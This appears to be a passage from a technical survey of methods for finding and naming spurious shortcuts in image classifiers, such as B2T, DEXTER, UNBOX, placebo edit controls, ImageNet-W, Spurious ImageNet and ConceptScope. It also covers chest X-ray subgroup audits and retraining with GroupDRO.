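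The last step has a weakness, because a language model asked for a common theme will usually supply one. Alavi had a model compare captions of images that a classifier got confidently right with captions of images it got wrong or barely right. The model proposed differences such as pirate-themed settings and tufa formations. The instructions also affect what the model proposes. Alavi's prompt excluded the identity of the main object, and the model never proposed gender for CelebA, where gender is the known shortcut. Having the model summarise captions retrieved by random directions would show how often it proposes a theme when there is nothing to find.

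Zhang and colleagues support their names mainly with examples of retrieved images. DIM's directions return recognisable pears, lamps and turtles, while a PCA direction returns a mix of bridges and water. These examples are encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues already knew the subgroups in CIFAR-100 and Breeds, and they show three of the ten directions for each Breeds class.

### Keywords from captions of errors

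Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, avoid the outside collection by captioning the classifier's own errors. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), takes the misclassified validation images of one class, generates a caption for each, and extracts the common keywords. CLIP then checks each keyword *a*:

**score(*a*) = average cos(*a*, misclassified images) − average cos(*a*, correctly classified images).**

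Words that fit the whole class score close to zero. A constant gap between text and image embeddings cancels out, because the same word appears in both averages. Kim and colleagues evidently multiply the scores by 100, since two cosines can't differ by more than 2:

| Class | Keywords and scores |
|---|---|
| blond (CelebA) | man 1.06, player 0.35, face −0.28, actress −1.63 |
| waterbird | bamboo forest 3.61, bamboo 2.85, forest 2.27, bird −0.09 |
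| landbird | seagull 3.10, beach 2.45, water 1.51, lake 1.25 |

A high-scoring keyword describes the images on which the classifier fails, so it is usually the opposite of the shortcut. For example, "man" scores highly for blond hair because the classifier associates blond hair with women and fails on images of blond men.

CLIP gave "seagull" the highest score of any keyword for the landbird class, which should not contain gulls because they are waterbirds. The captioning model probably inferred "seagull" from the sea behind the bird, the same mistake the classifier made. A developer who took the keyword literally would collect photographs of gulls, when the classifier needs photographs of landbirds over water.

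Kim and colleagues validate the score by showing that it has a correlation of −0.95 with "subgroup accuracy" across the waterbird keywords. However, they define subgroup accuracy as the area under a curve measuring how well similarity to the keyword separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. For "bamboo" it is 0.29, which means that a random misclassified image is more similar to the word than a random correctly classified image 71% of the time. The score compares the average similarity in the same two sets of images, so the two measures were almost certain to correlate strongly.

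Their test with prompts is more informative. They used CLIP itself as the classifier and added keywords to its class descriptions, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". On Waterbirds, keywords with positive scores raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, while keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. On CelebA, positive keywords raised it from 76.2% to 80.0%, and negative ones lowered it to 72.9%. The score therefore distinguishes useful words from useless ones, at least for CLIP.

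The main keywords are fairly stable across captioning models. Five models all produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", although only one produced "rainforest" or "lake". Kim and colleagues expect worse captions for medical and satellite images. A keyword can also reveal wrong labels instead of a weakness in the classifier. The keyword "bee" for ImageNet's "fly" class came from photographs of bees mislabeled as flies.

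### Generating images that excite the classifier

Another approach needs no photographs at all. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for a text prompt whose generated images the classifier assigns confidently to a chosen class:

1. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a fixed sentence.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws a picture from the sentence.
3. The classifier gives the probability *p* of the chosen class, and the loss is −log *p*.
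4. Gradients of the loss adjust a list of numbers placed in front of BERT's input, which changes the words BERT chooses.

The gradients become very weak over this long path, so DEXTER has a second loss that trains BERT to predict the words that have worked best on average so far. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, this loss raised the share of generated images that activated the chosen class from 12% to 75%.

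A prompt with just the class name reached 65%. It did almost as well as DEXTER (86% against 88%) on the 15 classes where the important features are core features, but much worse (43% against 63%) on the 15 where they are spurious. This pattern is expected if DEXTER finds cues that the class name leaves out, although the results varied widely between classes.

A second model writes a report by captioning 50 of the generated images and summarising the captions. Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One training set had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, and another was balanced. People gave the reports average ratings between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5, but they already knew about the biases in the datasets, so the ratings do not show whether they would have found the bias from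 the reports.

DEXTER needs the classifier's weights to compute gradients, but *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only its output probabilities, so it can be used on a commercial service that hides everything else. UNBOX replaces the gradients with written feedback. At each step, it draws an image, compares the new probability with a moving average of earlier ones, and measures how far the probability is below a target. A lookup table turns these two numbers into advice, such as making small changes in the same direction or trying a different subject. One language model uses the advice to suggest an edit to the prompt, and another makes the edit. UNBOX also tests single words from successful prompts by drawing each one alone, and keeps the five that activate the class most.

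UNBOX's search is slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a class can take just over four hours at the limit of 1,000 steps. DEXTER takes about ten minutes. UNBOX also does poorly on cues that are hard to put into words, such as the foliage textures behind howler monkeys.

Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar the resulting words are to the true class names. For a vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49, while three methods that use the classifier's weights scored between 0.27 and 0.40. For a ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and the best of the three scored 0.77. As Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge, the similarity score is a poor test for shortcuts because it rewards naming the core feature. If a classifier recognises a snorkel by the water, the right answer is "water", but that answer lowers the score.

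The names may also reflect the image generator rather than the classifier. On Waterbirds, UNBOX found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds by having a model describe the generated images the classifier accepted, then picking out the most frequent descriptions. But image generators usually draw ducks on water and songbirds on branches, so the same words might come up even for a classifier that ignored the background. Running UNBOX on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds would test this, much as the DEXTER study did with its balanced set of faces.

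B2T, DEXTER and UNBOX have all been through the same retraining test. CLIP sorts the training images into groups using the discovered words, and GroupDRO then trains a new classifier on those groups. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| B2T keywords | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| DEXTER words | 90.5% | 91.3% |
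| UNBOX words | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| true group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

CLIP can clearly sort the images using these words. But high accuracy after retraining does not show that a particular name is right, because "forest", "bamboo" and "land" could all pick out roughly the same waterbirds. Checking names this way also requires the training images, even when the naming method does not.

### Whether people form correct hypotheses

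Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested names on new images. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four groups of images from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of errors. Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each saw the top 20 images from 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the students wrote down where they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses.

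To check a hypothesis such as "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find candidate images and selected up to 40 matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of the whole class. They found enough matching images (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the hypothesis, out of 20 |
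|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Yet PlaneSpot had found more planted blindspots than Domino in SpotCheck, so success on planted errors may not carry over to what people conclude from natural ones. People also find themes easily, since the descriptions they wrote for random errors (last row) still fitted nearly nine of the 20 images on average.

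The number of images that fitted a hypothesis was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about such groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods cause this by picking out the worst images of a kind, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. Consistency among retrieved photographs, the main support for DIM's names, is therefore weak evidence that a name is right.

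People also described the same images differently. Three students described each group of images, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, all three differed. A single summary, whether from a person or a language model, does not show this uncertainty.

Explanations of individual predictions do not reliably reveal unknown biases. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted artefacts. They then tested explanations that highlight the important parts of the image, measure the influence of chosen concepts, or rank training images by their influence on a prediction. None of the three was effective when the user did not know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.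 The highlighting methods also suggested that models relied on artefacts they did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for this task. The findings of Adebayo and colleagues are still a reason for caution about InfEmbed's lists of influential training images.

Scoring a name involves judgement even when the shortcut is known. Before running a discovery method on five datasets, Alavi listed the words that would count as correct for each shortcut. In one run, the method was scored correct on two of the five under strict matching, which did not accept "watermarks" for "watermark", and on four when plurals also counted.

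### Editing the named cue

The most direct check is to change the named cue while keeping the core feature, then measure the classifier's output. Alavi removes the cue from the 100 highest-margin training images of a class and adds it to the 100 lowest-margin held-out images of the same class. If the classifier uses the cue, removing it should lower the margin and adding it should raise the margin.

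Alavi checked a named cue by comparing the effect of editing it with the effects of two controls, a slight change in brightness and a slight blur. The cue passed if its edit had a significantly larger effect than both. In one test on Waterbirds, swapping the background lowered the margins of the highest-scoring landbirds by 9.9 on average, compared with 0.01 for the brightness change and 3.0 for the blur.

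The controls were too weak. Alavi later tried *placebo* edits, which make the same kind of change but keep the cue. A placebo replaces a water background with another water background, moves a watermark without removing it, or swaps a cow for another country object. Of 30 placebo tests, 10 passed as if they had found a real shortcut.

This happens because of how the images were chosen. Suppose a landbird's margin is 5, plus or minus 2 depending on incidental details of its background, such as a branch that resembles a wing. The images with the highest margins are those where the details helped, so they start at 7. Replacing one forest with another draws new details at random, and the average falls back to 5. This drop of 2 would occur whether or not the classifier relies on forests. A slight change in brightness keeps the original details and causes almost no drop, so compared with it, the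 placebo of swapping forests appears to reveal a bias. Images with the lowest margins shift upwards for the same reason.

A control therefore has to disturb the image as much as the real edit does. If replacing a forest background with water lowers the margin by 8 and replacing it with another forest lowers it by 2, the type of background accounts for the remaining 6. In measurements on Waterbirds, placebo removals lowered the margin by 1.6 to 2.3, and real removals lowered it by 8.6 to 9.1.

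Alavi then repeated the tests with placebo edits added to the controls:

| Edit tested | Passed with brightness and blur controls | Passed with placebo controls added |
|---|---|---|
| a second, independent placebo | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| a real cue, first round | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| a cue already corrected by retraining | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The new controls removed every false alarm without losing any of the first-round cues. Alavi chose these controls after seeing the earlier results, so a test on new datasets would be stronger evidence. Some edits, such as adding a watermark to a clean image, have no natural placebo, although removing an existing watermark can be compared with moving it.

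Passing this test is stronger evidence that the classifier uses the edited feature than that the candidate's name is accurate. In the Waterbirds run, "waterfront scenes", "vegetation" and "bamboo" were all tested with the same background swap, so their results were identical. The swap shows that the classifier uses the background, but not whether bamboo matters more than other plants. Names such as "a sailboat" were not tested because they had no matching edit.

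An image generator can make more specific edits, but it brings new errors. Redrawing part of an image is enough to change the margin, so the matching control redraws the same region from a description of its current content. The generator may also fail to make the requested edit, which can cause a correct name to fail the test. On the bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, although some of the edits were not meant to change it.

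The generator can also change the core feature. On CelebA, the hypothesis that the difficult photographs were more likely to "feature a man" was correct and passed the test of margins, but Alavi's procedure then rejected it because 11 of the 33 edits checked appeared to change the hair colour or the person. If the hair changes along with the gender, a change in the classifier's score for "blond" can't be attributed to gender.

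## What is found in ordinary trained classifiers

Nobody can work out what share of an ordinary classifier's biases a search has found, because there is no list of known biases to check against, unlike for a classifier with planted biases. Editing images can still show that a classifier uses a particular cue. If a classifier has low accuracy on a group of images in one dataset and on the same kind of images in new data, the weakness is real, even if its cause is unclear. Counting how often turtles appear on beaches doesn't show whether a classifier trained on those photographs uses the beach.

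### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, naming a carton factory or its contact person. Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 focuses on this watermark when it recognises cartons. None of the 50 carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and the network classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all 1,000 classes.

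To measure how much classifiers rely on watermarks, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. It doesn't have to match the watermarks in the training images, because the networks respond more to the presence of a watermark than to its wording. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points across all the models tested.

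The clearest evidence comes from the images of cartons. Placing text across the middle of these images raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points, from 24 of the 50 images to 44, even though the text should make the object harder to recognise. The average rise across models was 26.7 points.

The drop in overall accuracy is harder to interpret. ResNet-50's average predicted probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7. If the network had labelled every newly misclassified image "carton", its average confidence in those labels could have been at most about 29%. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from the text covering the object or suggesting some other class. For one version of CLIP, accuracy fell by 4.4 points while the average carton probability rose by 0.01, so wrong "carton" predictions can explain almost none of that drop. An overlay that hid the same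 pixels without looking like a watermark would help separate these effects.

Li and colleagues tested two other cues, texture and background. To test texture, they used ImageNet photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. To test background, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the object's own class and from random classes. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Vision transformers (ViTs) are networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches.

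| Model | Normal accuracy | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Redrawn texture | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | −6.7 | +26 | −62.6 | −5.4 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16, new last layer | 81.9% | −7.8 | +18 | −67.3 | −10.4 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16, all layers retrained | 85.3% | −5.4 | +24 | −67.0 | −4.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.6% | −4.5 | +12 | −61.3 | −3.7 |

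All of these models are affected by all three changes. The texture figures are the least specific, since redrawing a photograph can distort an object's shape as well as its texture. The results for SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, depend heavily on how it is adapted to ImageNet. It lost about twice as much accuracy from random backgrounds as the ordinary ViT-B/16 when only a new last layer was trained, but slightly less than the ViT-B/16 when all layers were retrained.

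The carton column is rough because each image is worth two points. Here ResNet-50 gains 30 points instead of 40 because Li and colleagues had retrained its last layer, a difference of five images. CLIP's gain of 12 points is six images. CLIP may have learned the cue from its own training data, since LAION, the source of some versions' training images, also contains watermarked cartons. (Retraining on restyled images to reduce reliance on texture increased the carton gain, a side effect that belongs with the methods that edit images.)

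These models all date from 2022 or earlier. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL, on photographs with and without the cues that usually accompany an object. All the models recognised objects less well without the cues, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the class. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL came out in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Photographs without the usual cues may also be harder for other reasons, such as the object being smaller or partly hidden.

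Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure how much a prediction depends on parts of the image outside the object. They remove one of the image's 196 patches at a time and record how much the probability of the true class falls. They then divide the largest drop from a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop from a patch inside it. Drops of 0.06 outside and 0.04 inside give a ratio of 1.5, and any ratio above 1 suggests a spurious cue. On ImageNet, networks with the same architecture but different training differed substantially in their reliance on such cues. In some classes, several networks relied strongly on them for many images, often because of watermarks or backgrounds.

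The cue that Li and colleagues found, a watermark across the middle of a carton, lies inside the carton's box, so it counts as part of the object and is missed as a spurious cue. Removing single patches can also understate a cue that fills much of the picture, such as a meadow, because the rest of it stays visible.

### Class-wise neural PCA

ImageNet-W tests one cue that people had already noticed. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues not known in advance. They looked for *harmful* spurious features, those that make the classifier predict a class even when no object of that class is in the picture.

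Neuhaus and colleagues' method, class-wise neural PCA, starts from the network's last layer. To score a class, this layer multiplies each input by the class's weight for that input and adds up the products. The method keeps the products separate. For a ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 numbers per image for the class "hummingbird", each showing how much one input adds to the hummingbird score. An input with a weight of zero for the class adds nothing.

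They then apply PCA to these numbers across the class's training images. Let ψ be the list of products for one image, ψ̄ its average over the class, and *v* one of the PCA directions. The contribution of that direction to the class score is

**(sum of the entries of *v*) × (*v* · (ψ − ψ̄)).**

The contributions of all the directions add up exactly to the difference between the image's score and the class average. Suppose there are only two products, and an image exceeds their averages by 3 and 1, so its score is 4 above average. If the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), the image's projections onto them also happen to be 3 and 1. Each direction contributes the sum of its entries times the projection, so the first contributes 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and the second −0.2 × 1 = −0.2, which add up to 4.

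This contribution has two advantages over a direction in CLIP space. It is part of the classifier's calculation, so it certainly affects the score. It also has a definite sign, because reversing *v* reverses both factors and leaves their product unchanged, whereas the sign of DIM's directions is arbitrary. But PCA still chooses directions by variance, and a direction whose entries add up to zero contributes nothing to the score, however much the images vary along it.

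Neuhaus and colleagues therefore next select the directions that matter to the class. For each of the 128 directions with the most variance, they start from a plain grey image and alter it, within a fixed limit, to maximize the direction's contribution. They keep the ten directions whose images the network assigns to the class most confidently. This works only with a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because with an ordinary network the images would be meaningless noise.

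A person then examines the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The person marks the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, all five training images contain that thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoid the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes.

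By these figures, at most 89 classes had more than one such feature. Multiple biases may be more common than that, since people saw only ten directions per class and applied a strict test. Some of the features are quite specific. The network labels bird feeders with no bird "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. Such errors are hard to detect with the ordinary test set, because it contains few photographs of a feeder alone.

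*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* had earlier found spurious features in 357 classes, using weaker criteria and examining single neurons instead of combinations. For hummingbirds, its five neurons responded to similar images, and the search missed the feeder. According to the 2023 supplement to *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the earlier search reported no spurious feature in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose for their benchmark. A class's absence from one of these lists is weak evidence that it has no shortcut.

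### Measuring harm with Spurious ImageNet

The benchmark, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Each photograph shows the feature without the class object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues test whether a classifier gives the feeder photographs a lower hummingbird probability than it gives ImageNet's test images of hummingbirds. The score for each class is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which in this example is the chance that a random hummingbird image gets a higher hummingbird probability than a random feeder image. They average the score over the 100 classes.

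The table also shows the effect of SpuFix, a correction that needs no retraining. SpuFix subtracts from the class score any positive contribution from a direction that people marked as spurious.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy with SpuFix | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 56.8% | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 84.8% | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 87.1% | 0.907 |
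| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 87.0% | 0.913 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% | 0.919 | 89.8% | 0.925 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, reduces the reliance but does not remove it. SpuFix helps the robust ResNet-50 most, which makes sense because Neuhaus and colleagues found the directions in that network. To transfer the correction to another network, they look for the direction in its weighted features that has the largest covariance with the original contribution. DIM uses the same criterion to match CLIP embeddings with a training record. The smaller gains in other networks may mean that the match is imperfect or that those networks also use different cues.

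The benchmark does not measure how often a classifier makes these mistakes in practice. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the wrong class, which excluded photographs of feeders that were easy to classify. This is reasonable for comparing models on difficult images, although it puts the four models used for selection at a disadvantage.

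A high AUC does not guarantee correct predictions either. Suppose a classifier assigns the class "hummingbird" a probability of 99% for every photograph of a hummingbird and 60% for every photograph of an empty feeder. The AUC is 1, yet the classifier labels every empty feeder as a hummingbird. The share of feeder photographs it labels as hummingbirds would be a useful second figure.

### ConceptScope and biases in the data

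A search that starts from a classifier's errors misses any shortcut that causes no errors on the test images. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) avoids this by searching the training images directly.

Choi and Lim use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Ideally, each position in the list responds to one recognisable concept, such as sand or a turtle's shell. They trained theirs on CLIP embeddings of patches of ImageNet photographs, so they can see where in an image a concept appears. GPT-4o names the concepts, but the next steps don't use the names.

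For each class, ConceptScope first separates *target* concepts, which help to recognise the class, from *context* concepts, which merely accompany it. It does this by masking. CLIP measures the similarity between the class name and three versions of an image: the whole image, the image with the concept's region removed, and the region alone. The alignment score is the average of two ratios:

**½ × (whole image / image without the concept + concept alone / whole image).**

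Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". Removing the shell lowers the similarity to 0.20, and the shell alone has a similarity of 0.27, so the shell scores ½ × (0.30/0.20 + 0.27/0.30) = 1.2. Removing the sand lowers the similarity only to 0.29, and the sand alone has a similarity of 0.15, so the sand scores about 0.77. A concept counts as a target if its average score over the class is far enough above the mean for all concepts. Otherwise, it counts as context.

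ConceptScope counts a context concept as a *bias* concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. In ImageNet, for instance, about 75% of leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater. ConceptScope also linked "bridegroom" to East Asian settings and, in the scene dataset SUN397, ice rinks to New York City. Across ImageNet, SUN397 and the food dataset Food101, it found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class.

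This figure describes the datasets. The only trained classifier used to calculate it is CLIP, which evaluates the masked images. A network trained on ImageNet might use all of a class's bias concepts, one of them or none.

The rule for bias concepts is relative, like DIM's median rule. It compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. If blue sky were equally common behind every kind of vehicle, it could count as a bias for all of them, although it would not help a classifier tell them apart. The result also depends on CLIP's associations. If CLIP strongly associates turtles with beaches, sand alone could resemble "sea turtle" enough to count as a target.

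In a separate test, Choi and Lim measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They split each class's validation images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than the training average. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, followed by when only the target concepts were strong, then when only the bias concepts were strong, and was lowest when both were weak. The lower accuracy with weak bias concepts is consistent with the networks using context, but the images were not edited copies of each other, so they may have differed in other ways. For example, a turtle photographed in an unusual place may also be in an unusual pose.

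The concepts a sparse autoencoder finds may depend on its random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations of the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features from different runs still lay in roughly the same region of the space, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region differently each time.

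The same percentages may not hold for images, but the result is a reason to check whether an individual bias concept reappears when the autoencoder is retrained. Choi and Lim trained four autoencoders, and the overall benchmark scores varied by less than two points. This is reassuring about the method as a whole, but it does not show that the same concepts appeared in each run or that the average of 2.45 would stay the same for each class. In GPT-2, the stable features carried most of the useful information, so a prominent concept such as a beach may be safer to rely on than a rare one.

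### DIM on Hard ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues applied DIM to Hard ImageNet to show what it finds when there are no subgroup labels. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on the 15 classes, and extracted five directions per class. DIM's naming step gave these names to the two most biased subgroups and the best one:

| Class | Names of the two biased subgroups | Name of the best subgroup |
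|---|---|---|
| balance beam | little kids playing; women's uneven bars event | balance beam |
| dog sled | people skiing on snow; a lot of dogs | dog sleds |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network relies on children and gymnastics scenes to recognize balance beams, and on snow and dogs to recognize dog sleds. All four are plausible shortcuts, but they report no accuracy figures for the subgroups and no test with the snow or the children removed.

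There is also confusion about how they decided which subgroups were biased. They used "ablation accuracy", which they define as the drop in performance after masking the object, and they say that a higher value means more reliance on spurious features. These statements contradict each other. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, measure how often a network still assigns an image to its original class after someone has removed the object. If that accuracy stays high, the network must be using the surroundings. A large *drop* means the opposite, as a made-up example shows:

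| Subgroup of "balance beam" | Accuracy, beam visible | Accuracy, beam masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| with children | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| without children | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The network relies more on the surroundings in the images with children, where masked accuracy is higher but the drop is smaller. If Zhang and colleagues had ranked the subgroups by the drop, they would have called the images without children biased. The subgroup names they published suggest that they ranked by masked accuracy instead and described the measure wrongly, since "dog sleds" is the best subgroup and the biased ones are full of snow and dogs.

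Here, "biased" means relying on a cue, while in DIM's other experiments it means having low accuracy. The remedies differ, because adding more images of beavers to the training set is a sensible way to address low accuracy, but adding more images of balance beams with children would strengthen the shortcut.

The sample is also very small. Hard ImageNet has 750 validation images, or 50 per class, which leaves an average of ten for each of five subgroups. If the network still recognises six of ten masked images, the standard error of its accuracy is about 15 percentage points, so the ranking of subgroups could easily change with a new sample.

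Hard ImageNet provides firmer evidence of shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues collected outlines of the objects in its images, then removed the objects in three ways: painting the object grey, painting its bounding box grey, and covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the image. A vision transformer called DeiT, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, still picked the original class more than half the time with each method. The rate was several times lower on a comparison set of more typical ImageNet objects. This is partly because objects in Hard ImageNet are small and often off-centre, so ImageNet's standard cropping sometimes cuts them out of the picture.

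### Chest X-rays

Medical images usually come with records of the patient and the scan, which can help to find or explain a subgroup on which a classifier does poorly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* tests how much these records help on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR-JPG. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit planted the biases themselves, so the study evaluates the search method, not what ordinary classifiers learn. They trained small networks on data where support devices were a misleading cue for collapsed lungs, few images of enlarged hearts were lateral views, or some frontal views had wrong labels. They kept a network only if its accuracy was at least ten points lower on the affected images.

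They then ran Domino on embeddings of the images, the radiologists' reports, the scan records, or combinations of these. The table gives the average Precision@10 of the best of up to five groups that Domino found. The last row gives the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

| Input to the search | Support devices | Rare lateral views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
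| images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| scan records | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| images and scan records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| reports and scan records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| no search, all errors | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Scan records do very well on lateral views because they include the view. They do worst on wrong labels, where more than half of the runs using only records produced no valid group. An auditor of an ordinary classifier does not know which kind of failure to expect, so it makes sense to use several inputs. Words from the reports can also point to a cause indirectly. In the test with wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable", because hospitals usually take portable X-rays from the front.

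Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a ResNet-50 without planted biases to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpertPlus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They divided the validation images into 15 groups with a simplified version of Domino, using CLIP embeddings and the network's predictions but not the true labels. They then measured performance on 22,281 separate test images, so the performance gaps are not just a result of fitting noise in the validation images.

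The network's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and race. Its sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts it detects, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered groups and from 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded ones.

| Group | What its images have in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
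|---|---|---|---|---|
| all test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| A5 | positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | positive predictions, back-to-front view, pacemakers, Pacific Islander patients | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A9 | positive predictions, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A0 | men, high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

These ranges exaggerate the differences between kinds of patient, because the network's predictions helped to define the groups. The figures for all test images imply that about 15% show an enlarged heart and that just under 60% of the network's positive predictions are right. Simply grouping all the positive predictions together would therefore give an accuracy of just under 60%, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Group A5 has almost exactly these figures, and Bissoto and colleagues found no patient or scan property that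 explains the group.

The same effect can produce low sensitivity in groups with mostly negative predictions. The AUC does not depend on the threshold for a positive prediction, and it differed significantly from the rest only in group A5. Even that difference may partly come from grouping images with similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. Clustering the embeddings without the predictions would show how much of the difference remains.

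Groups A4 and A14 both contain many images with support devices, and their records are otherwise similar, but sensitivity is 0.39 for A4 and 0.15 for A14. The estimate for A4 is uncertain by 0.18 in either direction, so the true gap could be much smaller. If the gap is real, its cause is missing from the records, and a radiologist would have to look at the images to find it.

Bissoto and colleagues repeated the search with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and texts. The gaps were similar, but the descriptions changed. Four of the 15 new groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, and a group of older patients replaced the one with a high body mass index. A description that appears with only one embedding may reflect the embedding as much as the classifier.

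Pacemakers appeared in a weak group both times, which makes them a better candidate for a real shortcut. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the network with GroupDRO, using membership in A10 as the group label, balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so this increase could be due to chance.

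## Mitigation by retraining on discovered subgroups

After finding weak subgroups, a developer can retrain the classifier on the same images, changing either how much each subgroup counts or which part of the network learns from it. The developer can instead add new images that resemble the weak subgroups. Zhang and colleagues try both approaches with the subgroups DIM finds.

### Reweighting with GroupDRO

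GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group, but it shifts its attention between groups gradually. It gives each group *n* a weight *q*ₙ, and after each batch it multiplies that weight by

**exp(η × average loss in group *n*).**

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1, and the network minimises the weighted sum of the group losses. Zhang and colleagues set η to 0.1. If two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 2 and 0.5, their weights after ten updates are 0.82 and 0.18.

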